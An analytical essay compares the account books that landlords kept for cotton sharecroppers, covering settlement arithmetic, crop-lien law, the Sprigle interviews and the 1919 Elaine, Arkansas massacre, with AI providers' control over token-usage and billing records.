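# Sharecroppers, Landlords' Account Books and the Usage Records of AI Developers

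## The two kinds of record and how the cases are compared

When two parties trade, often only one of them does the measuring, and the other has to accept the figure or find a way to check it. Cotton sharecroppers in the American South were in that position from the years after the Civil War until well into the twentieth century. The landlord kept the account used to determine whether a family had made money that year or owed it. Businesses that buy answers from an AI model are in a similar position today, because the company that runs the model counts the units it bills for.

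The stakes were much higher for sharecropping families, who depended on the landlord for food, housing and credit, than they are for most AI customers, who risk an inflated invoice. In both cases, though, one party keeps the records used to work out what the other owes. Whether sharecropping is a useful precedent for AI billing depends on how far that similarity extends.

### The landlord's account

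A sharecropper farmed a plot of someone else's land with the owner's tools and animals, and was paid a share of the crop. The usual share was half, according to *Landlord and Tenant on the Cotton Plantation* (Woofter, Blackwell and colleagues, 1936), a federal survey of plantations in seven southeastern states. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Sharecropping and Tenant Farming in Alabama* gives a third for croppers who brought only their labour, so the share evidently varied.

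Croppers had no cash until harvest, so the landlord, or sometimes a merchant, supplied food, clothing and other goods on credit, called advances or the furnish. In the 1934 season, these advances averaged $12.80 a month per family for about seven months. A crop lien secured the debt by giving the creditor a legal claim on the crop until the debtor had paid. At the year-end settlement, the landlord subtracted the cropper's debts from the cropper's share and either paid out the difference or carried the shortfall forward.

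The law gave the landlord control of nearly everything relevant to that reckoning. Woodman (1979), in *Post-Civil War Southern Agriculture and the Law*, traced how southern courts came to treat the cropper as a wage labourer paid in cotton. A tenant who rented land possessed the crop and paid rent out of it, while a cropper possessed none of it until the landlord divided it.

Landlords and freed workers were already arguing over the form of payment in 1867. An official of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that oversaw the move from slavery to paid labour, reported from South Carolina that workers wanted their share in cotton, handed over as soon as it was ginned. Planters wanted to sell the whole crop first and pay in cash, so that they could collect what the workers owed them for supplies. The form of payment affected whether workers could check what they received. Anyone with a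 scale could weigh a share of the cotton, but a share of the proceeds depended on a sale price and a list of deductions, and the worker may have seen neither.

### What AI companies record

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces often shorter than a word. The provider (the company that runs the model for customers) uses software to count the tokens in each request and answer, and usually charges a set price per million tokens. Many newer models also produce reasoning tokens while working towards an answer. Customers pay for these too, but generally see only a summary of them.

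Hidden reasoning tokens can make up most of the bill. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and found between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every token of visible answer. They also give the providers' reasons for hiding these tokens, which are reasonable: raw reasoning is long and messy, competitors could use it to copy a model, and a provider that hides it can improve it without disturbing customers. But the provider knows both the true count and the count it reports, while the customer sees only the request, the final answer and the reported count. Sun and colleagues describe ways a provider could exploit this, but do not report a provider that did.

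A usage log is the record that the provider's servers write as they work. A typical entry holds the time, the customer's account, the name of the model and the token counts. For an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running code or sending messages, the log may also include each action. Customers can log what their own software sent and received, but that record doesn't cover what happens on the provider's servers.

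Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). No customer pays for it by the unit. The developer can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Governments are the main outside readers of this figure, since some laws apply only to models above a set amount of compute. If the developer rented its chips, the company that owns them will have its own record of the hours.

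### Paying to check

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows facts that the other needs and cannot observe. The uninformed party can often pay to learn those facts. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) worked out what sort of contract two people would sign if they knew in advance that this was possible.

Suppose an investor funds a firm's project, and only the firm learns what the project earned. An audit would show the investor the true figure, but it uses up resources. In the model the firm bears that cost, though the terms of the deal can pass it back to the investor. Before the project starts, the two sides agree which results will lead to an audit and what the firm will pay at each result.

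Now imagine they agree that the firm pays 100 after a good year and 60 after a bad one, with no audit in either case. The firm will report a bad year every time. So wherever there is no audit, the payment has to be a single fixed sum, $C$. Where there is an audit, the firm must have a reason to ask for it, so the payment $g(y)$ at result $y$ plus the cost of the audit has to come to less than $C$:

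$$g(y) + \text{audit cost} < C$$

Townsend then proves, under some assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, that the best contract of this kind requires an audit only when the result falls below some cut-off. This is close to ordinary debt, where the borrower either pays a fixed amount and keeps its books private, or says it cannot pay and lets the lender inspect them.

He also shows that the two sides can improve on this rule by having the investor audit only a random selection of the firm's claims of a bad year. The threat of an audit can still keep the firm honest, and the two sides spend less on audits. This matters for anyone who wants to check a very large number of small charges.

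In Townsend's model, the lender lacks information about the borrower. In sharecropping, the creditor was the informed party. The landlord kept the accounts, and the cropper who owed him money could see the cotton growing but not the ledger. If the model's logic is applied with the landlord as the informed party, he would owe the cropper a fixed sum, in effect a wage, and could pay less only after opening his books to prove that less was due. Under the actual arrangement, he could pay less on the basis of his own unverified figures. In the model, the payment under such a contract falls to the lowest amount the contract allows.

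The model covers only a single exchange, so it leaves out one reason why real landlords did not all behave that way. A landlord who wanted the same family back in the spring had some motive to deal honestly, and the strength of that motive depended on whether the family could go elsewhere.

An AI bill is like the cropper's account in that the party keeping the count gains when the count is higher. A flat monthly fee would remove the temptation to inflate the count, but the provider could still save money by quietly running a cheaper model, so the customer would need to check which model was used.

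### Debt bondage and the crediting of work

The definition of debt bondage in international law depends partly on bookkeeping. Under the United Nations Supplementary Convention on slavery, adopted in 1956, debt bondage arises when a debtor pledges his own labour, or that of someone under his control, as security for a debt and at least one of two conditions holds: the creditor does not credit the reasonably assessed value of the work against the debt, or the length and nature of the work have no defined limit.

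The condition about crediting requires an account, in which somebody values the work and enters that value against the debt. If the creditor does both, in a book that the worker cannot read, the worker has no good way to show that the entries are wrong. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery* (2016) reports that illiteracy and innumeracy let employers manipulate loans, interest and wages. Its description of tobacco farming in Malawi sounds much like the cotton South: farm owners lend tenants tools, deduct the cost from later earnings, and manipulate the debts until the charges exceed what the tobacco brought in.

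Under the other condition, work without a defined limit counts as debt bondage even if the creditor keeps honest books and credits every hour of it. The definition applies only to pledged labour, so it does not cover a company that overpays for tokens.

### Five questions for each case

The cases range from cotton ledgers to reports of training compute, and the same five questions apply to all of them:

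1. Who makes the record?
2. What can the other side observe for itself?
3. Who may inspect the original?
4. What happens to someone who disputes it?
5. Can the weaker party leave?

Who keeps a record matters mostly because of what that party stands to gain from a mistake. It also matters whether anyone else recorded the same events, since two records kept by people with opposed interests are much stronger evidence than one.

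The party that doesn't keep the record can usually observe some of what it covers, but rarely enough to check it. A cropper could remember what the family had fetched from the plantation store. An AI customer can count the tokens in the visible answer, at least where the provider has published the program that splits text into tokens. Hidden tokens are harder to check, and past bills are a poor guide to them because the same request can use quite different amounts of reasoning on different runs.

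An itemised statement, which lists each charge separately, is much better than a bare total, but it is still a copy. Only the original ledger or server log will show that someone changed an entry later.

In disputes, the law in practice differed from the law on paper. Woodman warns that a legal right means little to someone who has never heard of it or cannot pay a lawyer. Acting without a court was dangerous too, because the crop belonged to the landlord until he divided it, and a cropper who sold some of it early could go to prison for theft. In 1918 South Carolina's supreme court upheld the grand larceny convictions of two croppers who had done so.

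The evidence on whether indebted tenants could leave is mixed. An Alabama court ruled in 1888 that if a tenant stayed with the same landlord, an unpaid balance became an advance for the next year, with a lien on the next year's crop. Woodman argues that this trapped tenants, because any new lender's claim would rank behind the old one's. But *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States, says that an indebted tenant could often shed the debt just by moving to another plantation, "at least nowadays". Both may well be right, since Woodman is describing legal rules from the late nineteenth century and Myrdal is describing what people did decades later. Even a successful move would not recover money that the old landlord had wrongly kept. AI customers can usually change provider far more easily, but the new provider may bill them in the same way. All five reasoning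 models that Sun and colleagues compared in 2025, from three companies, charged for tokens that customers could not see.

### Errors, false entries and unfair terms

A debtor who thinks a total is too high may be looking at an honest error, a false entry, or a correct charge under bad terms. Knowing which matters because the remedy for one can be useless against another.

A clerk who has entered the same sack of flour twice in a debtor's account will usually strike out the duplicate once someone points it out. To spot the error, the debtor needs an itemised statement and a chance to compare it with receipts.

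A false entry is harder to deal with because its author has a reason to defend it, and may have altered the receipts as well. *ILO Indicators of Forced Labour* (2012), a guide for labour inspectors from the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, quotes a case from a mine in Pakistan. A worker had borrowed 20,000 rupees and repaid all but 4,000 when the middleman falsely claimed that he owed 40,000. Here the debtor needs a second record that the creditor did not make, and probably an official with the power to demand the original. (He may need more than that. The middleman's son was keeping watch outside the mine.)

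You can seldom tell from a single wrong line whether it was a mistake or a lie. A large number of accounts can help, because honest mistakes ought to favour each side about equally often. If nearly all the errors favour the party that keeps the books, that is evidence of dishonesty, although a clerk who corrects only the errors that cost his employer money would produce the same pattern.

Checking an account does not make its terms fair. In Alabama the usual interest on advances was 10 per cent, but merchants also charged more for goods on credit than for cash, and Encyclopedia of Alabama puts the combined cost at sometimes more than 50 per cent a year. For example, if a merchant sells $10 worth of goods for $12 on credit, adds a flat 10 per cent, and collects $13.20 seven months later, the customer has paid about 55 per cent a year. Every line of that account is accurate, so an auditor would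 pass it. The customer needs a rival lender, a group that can bargain over prices, or a law that limits them.

AI billing has a version of this that falls between a false entry and a bad bargain. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider could add an instruction to each request telling the model to think in as many steps as possible. The model would really produce the extra tokens, so the log would match the bill, but the customer would be paying for work that did nothing to improve the answer.

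## How cotton sharecroppers' accounts were settled

A sharecropping family's account for the year opened in late winter. According to Woofter and colleagues, most tenants had used up their earnings from the last crop by January or February and began to draw advances. In 1934, landlords on 86 per cent of the plantations in the federal survey provided advances. Very few did so for less than five months, and about a fifth for more than eight. More than half of the landlords had taken out short-term loans for the season, mostly from banks. They lent part of this money to their tenants, usually at a higher interest rate.

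Some families received cash, some took goods from the landlord, and some bought on account at a merchant's store, up to a monthly limit. In the autumn the family picked the cotton, a gin separated the fibre from the seed, and the landlord sold the bales. Settling time, as people called it, came near the end of the year.

Tenants usually saw the advances as income drawn early, not as debt. In a good year the sale of the crop cancelled them, and the family owed something only when the crop fell short.

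### The sum and who could check it

Write $s$ for the cropper's share, $p$ for the price per pound, $w$ for the weight of the crop, $A$ for the advances, $I$ for the interest on them, and $K$ for everything else the landlord charged, such as half the fertiliser, the ginning and any old debt. The balance is then

$$B = s \times p \times w - A - I - K$$

A negative $B$ was a debt.

| Term | What the cropper could observe | What the landlord had |
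|---|---|---|
| Share ($s$) | The agreement, seldom in writing | The same agreement |
| Weight ($w$) | The number of bales | The gin and warehouse papers |
| Price ($p$) | At best, the going rate in town | The buyer's payment |
| Advances ($A$) | The goods and cash the family took home | The book with the price of each item |
| Interest ($I$) | The rate, if the landlord stated it | The rate and the sum he applied it to |
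| Other charges ($K$) | Some of the materials, such as fertiliser | The bills |

Croppers generally knew how much they had grown, but turning that into money took papers that went to the landlord. American Heritage printed the recollections of a sharecropper named Ed Brown, who was the best cotton picker on his landlord's place. The landlord, a Mr Prince, wouldn't show him what the gin and the warehouse had written down, so Brown never knew what the crop had sold for or what his half should have been. A second record of the crop did exist in his case, and the man whose figures it could have tested was holding it. (Some plantations ran their own gin, and there even the weight came from the landlord's side. Coal miners had a similar problem with weight, and some of them won the right to check the weighing.)

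It doesn't take a big lie to change the result. Suppose a family makes four bales of 500 pounds each and cotton sells at 12 cents a pound. The crop brings $240, and the family's half is $120. Seven months of advances at the survey's average of $12.80 come to $89.60, and a flat 10 per cent on that is $8.96. Allow $15 for fertiliser and ginning:

$$120.00 - 89.60 - 8.96 - 15.00 = 6.44$$

So the family ends the year $6.44 ahead. If the landlord gives the price as 11 cents, the family's half of the proceeds falls by $10 and it ends the year $3.56 in debt. Misstating the price by about 8 per cent turns a small profit into a loss because the balance is a small difference between much larger sums.

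This family could owe money even if every entry in the book were true. Woofter and colleagues put cotton at 12 cents in 1935 but only 6 cents in 1932. By the same arithmetic, the family would owe $53.56 at 6 cents.

### What the credit cost

Landlords most often charged a flat 10 per cent, so the interest on a $100 loan was $10 whether it ran for three months or eight. Woofter and colleagues called the legal limits on interest "a fiction".

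A flat charge looks mild until you ask how long the family had the money. A family that drew its credit evenly over seven months and paid it all back at the end had the use of the average dollar for only three and a half months. As a yearly rate, that is

$$10\% \times \frac{12}{3.5} \approx 34\%$$

The survey's average annual rate was 37.1 per cent, based on an average charge of $11.16 per $100 over an average of 3.6 months. This is higher than 34 per cent because some landlords charged more than the usual 10 per cent. The rate varied by region, from about 19 per cent on the Atlantic coastal plain to 55 per cent along the Arkansas River. Landlords themselves paid about 10 per cent a year on government loans and 15 or 16 per cent to banks and merchants.

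Default explains a fairly small part of these rates, although the usual defence of them was that tenants were risky borrowers. Woofter and colleagues report a North Carolina study of 588 croppers in 1928 that allows a rough test. Lenders charged an average of 19 cents on the dollar and lost 5 cents to default. That left 14 cents on loans that ran for a little under six months, or about 28 per cent a year. Lenders still had to cover the cost of their own funds out of that, but farm owners in the same study were borrowing from banks at 6.5 per cent.

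Credit cost sharecroppers much more when they took it in goods than in cash. In North Carolina, croppers paid 21 per cent a year on cash advances from the landlord, 53 per cent on household supplies from the landlord, and 71 per cent on supplies from a merchant on the landlord's guarantee. Cash was also easier to track, because a family knew how many dollars it had received but might not know what price the storekeeper had written down for a sack of meal. Ed Brown's landlord agreed to lend him ten dollars a month at 15 per cent but, as Brown saw it, tried to supply as much of that as he could in meat and syrup from his own smokehouse.

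Plantation stores often marked up their prices as well. Gunnar Myrdal reports in *An American Dilemma* that some southerners told him this had become less common because tenants now spent weekends in town and could see what the shops there charged. If they were right, tenants could check the plantation store's prices against those on display in town, but they couldn't check the price the landlord had got for the cotton this way.

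### One set of books

Myrdal found that a tenant usually had to take the landlord's word for the sale price, the total of the advances and the interest on them. Few tenants had a written contract, and landlords seldom consulted them about when or how to sell. Tenants rarely kept itemised notes of their own, and producing them would mostly achieve nothing "except possibly to infuriate the landlord".

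Rupert Vance, a sociologist of the South, had made the same observation in 1935. *An American Dilemma* quotes his remark that a tenant's attempt to keep his own accounts was "often regarded as a personal insult to the landlord or credit merchant". Keeping a second set of figures implied that the landlord's word needed checking.

Henry Blake, a freedman from Arkansas, described what this was like from the other side in an interview for the Federal Writers' Project. In Facing History & Ourselves' *He Was Always Right and You Were Always Wrong*, Blake recalls that landlords gave no itemised statement and that their account prevailed however carefully the cropper had kept his. An argument over it could end in a shooting. (In 1919 sharecroppers around Elaine, in the same state, formed a union that sought itemised accounts.)

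None of this proves that the landlords' figures were false. On that point, Myrdal relies on what people said. White landowners who seemed honest in their other dealings took it for granted that they cheated their black tenants, and sometimes bragged about it. *An American Dilemma* also quotes interviews from a study by Davis, Gardner and Gardner. A large planter said that the only ways to make money from farming were to steal it from the tenants or to live very frugally. A businessman who knew the credit dealings of most landlords in his county said that practically all of them cheated somehow. A black landlord admitted doing "some of these things" himself.

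Admissions like these deserve more weight than complaints because the speaker gains nothing by making them, although a planter who says that everyone steals may be excusing himself. But nobody in these passages compares a ledger with the gin's receipts, so the passages don't show how much money was involved or how many accounts were wrong. Myrdal concluded cautiously that there were too many jokes and statements about crooked settlements for a student to dismiss the possibility of outright cheating.

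### Henry Williams's $700

In *What It Means to Be a Share-Cropper* (1948), the reporter Ray Sprigle described visiting Henry Williams of Sumter County, Georgia, a sharecropper for 29 years. In 1947 Williams had raised 17 bales of cotton and 10 tons of peanuts. Sprigle put cotton at about $200 a bale, including the seed, and peanuts at $200 a ton. At those prices the crop was worth about $5,400, and Williams's half was about $2,700.

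Williams's landlord gave him $700 without a statement. He had never received one, seen a bill from the plantation store, or learned what any of his crops had sold for.

The missing $2,000 had to cover fertiliser, tractor hire if the landlord supplied one, and the family's bill at the store. Sprigle thought that sum seemed "just a little high", and so did Williams. But Sprigle also wrote that the payment could have been perfectly fair, and that only the landlord knew whether it was.

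Sprigle gives enough detail to repeat the sum for the previous year, and for a second cropper, Henry Mann of Macon County. The table uses his $200 prices throughout:

| Settlement | Half share | Cash received | Implied deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, 1946 | $2,050 | $800 | $1,250 |
| Williams, 1947 | $2,700 | $700 | $2,000 |
| Mann, 1946 | $850 | $30 | $820 |
| Mann, 1947 | $1,300 | $242 | $1,058 |

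Between 1946 and 1947, Williams's half of the crop rose by $650 while his pay fell by $100, so the deductions must have grown by $750. Sprigle says that prices in 1947 were equal to those of 1946 "if not higher". If they were higher, the 1946 crop was worth less than the figure in the table, and the deductions grew by more than $750.

There are innocent explanations. A bigger crop takes more fertiliser and costs more to gin, the landlord may have brought in a tractor that year, and the family may have bought more at the store. An old debt is less likely, because Williams ended 1946 with cash in hand. As a rough comparison, *An American Dilemma* cites a study of the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta in 1936 that put the average sharecropper's credit at $162 a year, including credit for growing the crop. Prices had risen a lot by 1947 and Williams's crop was large, so $2,000 isn't impossible. I don't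 think these numbers are enough to show that anyone cheated. A bookkeeper with the gin tickets, the sale receipts and the store book could probably have settled the matter in an afternoon.

Williams may not have asked for an itemised statement. Sprigle spoke with at least 20 sharecroppers, and everywhere he heard that anyone who tried to "figure behind The Man" would get into trouble. Each sharecropper also admitted that he couldn't do the figures. An itemised statement would have been of little use to these men without someone they trusted to go through it with them.

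Sprigle called the whole system grand larceny. He based this partly on conversations with black business and professional people in three states, all of whom insisted that cheating croppers was standard practice. They gave him one instance after another, which might have been the best evidence in the piece, but unfortunately he didn't take notes.

### What the law gave the landlord

Landlords at first had to compete with merchants for control of the crop. The first crop-lien laws, which southern legislatures passed just after the Civil War, gave a lien on the crop to anyone who advanced supplies to a worker, and merchants used these laws to lend directly to freed people. From 1871 onwards, as Woodman shows, state after state gave landlords a lien for their advances as well as their rent, and ranked it ahead of all others. A merchant who lent to another man's cropper could now collect only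 after the landlord, and the crop might not cover even the landlord's claim. Many merchants moved their business to the hill country, and croppers in the plantation districts lost an alternative to their landlords' credit.

According to Duke University's *Sharecropping, Black Land Acquisition, and White Supremacy (1868-1900)*, North Carolina's acts of 1868 and 1877 let a landlord set the value of the crop at settling time. He didn't have to put the contract in writing or let the tenant see his ledger. Woodman adds that the second act abolished the distinction between croppers and renters, so the landlord possessed even a renter's crop until he divided it. A version of this rule is still in force under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Landlord's lien on crops for rents, advances, etc.; enforcement*, which gives the landlord possession of the crop until he has received his rent and advances,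 unless the two sides agree otherwise.

In terms of the formula, one party could name the price, add up the deductions and hold the cotton until he was satisfied.

Reconstruction legislatures gave workers a lien of their own to make sure that freed people got their shares, and it remained law after those governments fell. But it ranked below the landlord's lien for rent and supplies. If a large tenant had nothing left after paying his own landlord, the croppers who worked for him had no recourse.

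The rules on leaving also favored the landlord. A cropper who left before the end of the contract lost his entire share, no matter how much work he had done. A landlord who wrongfully drove a cropper off owed him what he would have earned, minus what he had earned elsewhere or could have earned with reasonable effort. So a cropper who began to distrust the accounts in August had to stay until December to receive his share, which was calculated from those same accounts.

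A sharecropper could leave after the settlement, and landlords found it hard to stop him through the civil courts. Woodman points out that suing a departed worker was a waste of money, since the worker owned nothing a court could take. Several legislatures therefore turned to the criminal law. Some made it a crime to hire a worker already under contract. South Carolina in 1897, and Georgia and Alabama in 1903, made it fraud to sign a labour contract, take an advance and then fail to do the work.

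Fraud requires an intention to cheat, which is normally hard to prove. Alabama's statute removed this difficulty. Reed College's *Sharecropping and the Predatory Practices of the South* explains that jurors could treat the broken contract and the unpaid advance as sufficient evidence of fraud. In cotton country an unpaid advance was poor evidence of fraud, because most people who left owing money had just had a bad year. The law made the employer's account more important, because an unpaid balance could now help send a man to prison.

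The US Supreme Court struck down the statute in *Bailey v. Alabama* in 1911. It held that a state may not use criminal law to force someone to work off a debt, because doing so violates the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, and the federal law against peonage. Alabama's legislature passed substantially the same law that March. Georgia's version stayed in force until the Court struck it down in *Taylor v. Georgia* in 1942.

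### How many families ended the year in debt

Despite these laws, only 13 to 15 per cent of tenants ended each year from 1930 to 1934 in debt, according to Myrdal, who drew on the federal survey. In 1934, 10 per cent of croppers were in debt, and they owed $55 on average, or a little over four months of advances. Renters, who had more freedom to borrow and spend, were in debt about three times as often. Woofter and colleagues attribute the croppers' lower debts partly to the landlord's control over their spending.

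These numbers can help in judging planters' ledgers because they didn't come from the ledgers alone. According to the appendix on method, fieldworkers interviewed tenants out of the landlord's presence, then checked each tenant's statement of his advances and his cash after settlement against the landlord's statement. They took the value of crops from sales records where they could, and compared government benefit payments with the county agent's files. They couldn't have relied only on ledgers, because many planters kept no permanent financial records and croppers usually had none.

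The method could still miss a landlord who had given his tenant a false price in December and repeated it to the fieldworker a few months later. It could catch a landlord who told the government one thing and his tenant another, but when the two statements agreed, only the sales records could have exposed him, and the survey didn't always have them. For tenants who had already moved away, fieldworkers had instructions to fill in the form from the landlord's information, which left out the tenant's side.

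The debt figure has other problems, and they don't all push the same way:

- The instructions counted doctors' bills, merchants' bills and mortgages on personal property as debt. Myrdal describes the 13 to 15 per cent as being in debt "to their landlords", which is narrower than what the survey measured.
- Debts dropped out of the count when croppers moved, because the old landlord wrote them off unless there was property to seize. Woofter and colleagues say that this materially reduced the percentage in debt.
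- Figures for the earlier years depended on what tenants could remember, and on which tenants were still living on a plantation to be asked.

The survey also asked whether tenants had lost, broken even or gained each year. By this measure, a smaller share came out in debt, 12.7 per cent in 1930 and 7.3 per cent in 1933. The instructions may explain some of the difference, because they counted food advances as part of a tenant's gain. A tenant who had received $150 in advances and still owed $50 at settling time was counted as having gained $100.

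Even a survey that counted every debtor correctly would not show whether the accounts were honest, because a landlord could keep more than his half without showing a debt. He could understate the price of the cotton and still pay the family a small balance. Henry Williams would have appeared in such a survey as a man who owed nothing and had $700.

### Did debt hold families in place?

Historians have argued for decades about how much the credit system explains. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), emphasised the country merchant's local monopoly on credit. They argued that he charged high rates and insisted on cotton as security, so farmers couldn't grow their own food and had to borrow again the next year. Robert Higgs, in *Competition and Coercion* (1977), and later Price Fishback gave more weight to competition for labour. They argued that planters needed workers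 and tenants could move, so a landlord who treated tenants badly enough would lose them.

Woodman's legal history supports the idea of a debt trap. As in Alabama, an old debt could follow a tenant into the next season in Mississippi and Georgia, where a good harvest might go straight to the old creditor. Mississippi's courts let a lender and a borrower agree that the first money from the new crop would go towards the old debt. A Georgia lender could take everything a family owned as payment, then return it all as next year's advance, secured by a new lien on the crop.

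There is also solid evidence that planters competed for workers. Brannen (1924), in *Relation of Land Tenure to Plantation Organization*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, lists keen competition among planters for labour as one reason tenancy replaced gang labour after the Civil War. He also describes an exodus of workers from the plantations during and after the First World War. Brannen got much of his information from planters and business men, and workers may have felt less free to leave than these sources suggest. Still, according to the historian Edward Ayers, whom Reed College quotes, more than half of the South's share tenants stayed on a farm for a year or less, and those with the heaviest debts were the most likely to leave.

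That last fact counts against the strong version of the debt-peonage story. If debt tied people down, the heaviest debtors should have moved least. Ayers's explanation is that a farmer needed a local reputation as a reliable worker to get credit on anything but terrible terms, and he lost that reputation when he left the district.

Myrdal took a middle view. He thought a tenant was most likely to succeed in moving away from a debt if he was a bad worker whom the landlord didn't much want to keep. A good worker might have had a harder time. By custom no landlord would take on a tenant whom the last one had not released, and planters looked down on a "tenant-stealer". Forcing debtors to stay had become less common in the 1930s, when labour was plentiful. Myrdal was sure that some debt peonage remained, but he doubted the claim in a 1939 Georgia Baptist resolution that more black people were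 in debt slavery than had ever been slaves.

The laws against hiring away workers can be read as evidence for both sides. Planters asked for them because workers sometimes left, neighbours sometimes made better offers, and the planters weren't content to let the market decide.

How much families would have gained from honest books depends on whether landlords had to compete for them. If they did, the going rate for a year's work would have limited what any landlord could take. A landlord who stopped understating the cotton price could have charged more for credit or offered a smaller share of the crop instead, and families might have ended up about as poor as before. If landlords didn't have to compete, families lost whatever money landlords kept by understating the price, and seeing the ledger might have helped them recover it. The custom against poaching tenants suggests that competition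 was weak in ordinary years. It was probably stronger when workers had somewhere else to go, as they did during the First World War.

The landlords' bookkeeping can explain only part of the sharecroppers' losses. An index of the cotton price relative to the cost of living fell from 94 to 44 between 1929 and 1932, according to Woofter and colleagues. In the example of the four-bale family, a drop from 12 cents a pound to 6 costs the family $60, six times as much as the landlord's false penny. The collapse hurt landlords too, and many lost their land to their lenders.

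Competition for workers was supposed to keep landlords' accounts honest. Myrdal found that southerners widely recognised that a landlord needed a reputation for honest dealing to get and keep good workers, and this must have restrained some landlords. But a tenant who never saw a price or a bill could judge his landlord only by the final payment, perhaps by comparing it with what his neighbours got. If all the landlords nearby understated the price by about the same amount, no tenant's payment would have looked unusually low. Sprigle's Henry Williams had moved repeatedly in search of something better, never spending more than five years on one plantation, but in 29 years none of his landlords had shown him an account.

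## Elaine, Arkansas, 1919: sharecroppers who sought itemised accounts

In 1919 a group of sharecroppers in Phillips County, Arkansas, hired a lawyer to make their landlords produce the accounts. Nearly four in five of the county's people were black, and they raised most of its cotton, but white voters held all the political power and no black person sat on a jury. The suit never got past collecting fees. Within a day of a shooting at a union meeting near Elaine, white mobs were killing black people across the district, and a month later some of the survivors were on trial for murder.

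### What the croppers were paid

The Crisis (1919), the magazine of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), set out the complaint that December. Planters had taken many croppers' cotton in October 1918 but didn't settle for it until July 1919, and they gave no monthly statements. A cropper learned only at settlement what the landlord had charged him for June 1918. By then he had little hope of proving that he never received the goods. The next crop was also in the ground, and under the usual rule he would lose his share of it if he left over the old account.

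Southern Exposure's *The Elaine Massacre*, which draws on The Crisis, a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and interviews in the area, adds that planters were paying croppers 15 cents a pound when cotton sold for about 40. For a cropper's half of a 500-pound bale, that meant

$$250 \times \$0.15 = \$37.50 \quad\text{instead of}\quad 250 \times \$0.40 = \$100$$

The article doesn't make clear which crop the 15 cents was for. If it was for the 1918 crop, the 1919 price is the wrong comparison. But even at the 1917 price of 28 cents, the half-bale would have been worth $70.

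Cotton sold for 11 cents a pound in 1915. The Crisis points out that the later rise in price made it harder to keep sharecroppers in debt, and that they began to press for itemised settlements.

Ed Ware, who farmed about 120 acres near Elaine, knew more about prices than most because he owned a Ford and drove passengers to Helena, the county seat. The anti-lynching journalist Ida B. Wells-Barnett interviewed him and other prisoners, and published his account in her pamphlet *The Arkansas Race Riot* (1920). On 26 September 1919 his merchants offered him 24 cents a pound for newly ginned cotton, then 33. When he refused, they said they would take it at that price anyway. Three days later he went to Helena, found a firm paying 44½ cents, and turned his affairs over to a lawyer. The merchants' better offer was $57.50 less than the Helena price for a 500-pound bale.

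William Wordlow told Wells-Barnett that he had been charged $226.25 for four months' groceries for a family of three, and that he didn't owe that much. The charge comes to about $56 a month, more than four times the average advance in the 1934 survey. Prices were higher in 1919 than in 1934, but not four times as high. Without a list of the groceries, nobody can say how much of the charge was false.

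### The lawyer and the union

Black farmers had been taking such complaints to Ulysses S. Bratton, a white lawyer in Little Rock, since the autumn of 1918. He had earlier worked for the government, prosecuting planters in Phillips County for peonage. According to RealClearHistory's *Americans Guilty of Biggest Mass Murder in U.S* (2017), one visitor came from Ratio, a settlement where a plantation manager had refused to give croppers an itemised account.

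At Ratio, 68 croppers from the Fairthy plantation decided to hire Bratton. According to The Crisis, they believed that a mob would kill any black lawyer who took a white planter to court, and they feared that a white lawyer from the county would take their money and do nothing. Bratton's firm agreed to handle the cases for $50 each in cash and a percentage of whatever it recovered. The $50 was a lot of money for a cropper, though less than the $62.50 that the price gap could cost him on a single bale. Many had no cash and offered Liberty Bonds, which the government had sold to pay for the war.

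The sharecroppers wanted statements of their accounts and a settlement based on the right figures. Some also planned to go before a federal grand jury and charge planters with peonage, which would have taken part of the dispute out of the county's control. They had reason to hurry because their landlord had settled for the 1918 crop in July without itemising anything, and two carloads of their 1919 cotton were about to leave with no settlement at all.

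Meanwhile the Progressive Farmers and Household Union of America was spreading through the district. Robert L. Hill and a physician, V. E. Powell, had incorporated it in 1918, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Progressive Farmers and Household Union of America (PFHUA)*. The union had passwords and secret handshakes, like a fraternal lodge, and a joint stock company for buying land. Archivists at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) record that it had a lodge at Ratio and sought out Bratton to represent its members, so the 68 croppers' case and the union's were probably closely connected.

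Members had more than one reason for joining. Ware testified that he had paid $10 hoping to get 160 acres of government land, which he said Hill had promised. Hill called himself a "U.S. Detective" on the basis of a correspondence course, and the promise of land may well have been worthless. The union's legal plan was more solid. According to a lecture by OLLI at George Mason University, based on Robert Whitaker's book *On the Laps of Gods*, the union wanted an accounting of sales and expenses, would go to court if it didn't get one, and had identified 21 landowners it could sue.

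Lack of knowledge was a much smaller obstacle in Phillips County than it was for the sharecroppers Ray Sprigle met in Georgia decades later, who told him they couldn't do the figures. About three-quarters of the county's black men of voting age could read and write. The croppers at Ratio knew which papers they needed and had begun to pay someone to get them.

### The shooting at Hoop Spur

On the night of 30 September, about 100 people, most of them sharecroppers, attended a union meeting in a church at Hoop Spur, three miles north of Elaine. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Elaine Massacre of 1919* says the union had posted armed guards outside. A car stopped nearby carrying deputy sheriff Charles Pratt, railway security officer W. A. Adkins and a black prisoner who worked for the jail. In the gunfight that followed, Adkins died and Pratt was wounded.

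Pratt testified that the guards fired before he or Adkins had drawn a gun. Union members told Wells-Barnett that several carloads of white men fired into the church without warning. Bullet holes in the walls might have helped settle who fired first, but according to her pamphlet white men burned the church down the next day.

The sheriff sent out a posse in the morning. Between 500 and 1,000 armed white people came from neighbouring counties and across the river in Mississippi. Mobs hunted black people through the woods and fields. More than 500 federal soldiers arrived on 2 October. That day white men killed four brothers named Johnston, who had no part in the union and were on their way home from a hunting trip.

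At Ratio, twelve miles from Hoop Spur, Bratton's son Ocier was collecting the fees and writing receipts. Armed white men arrested him and the croppers with him, although The Crisis says none of them had yet heard about the shooting. He spent a month in jail on a murder charge. The grand jury then indicted him for barratry, the offence of stirring up lawsuits, and later that day officials told him he could go if he left in secret to avoid a mob.

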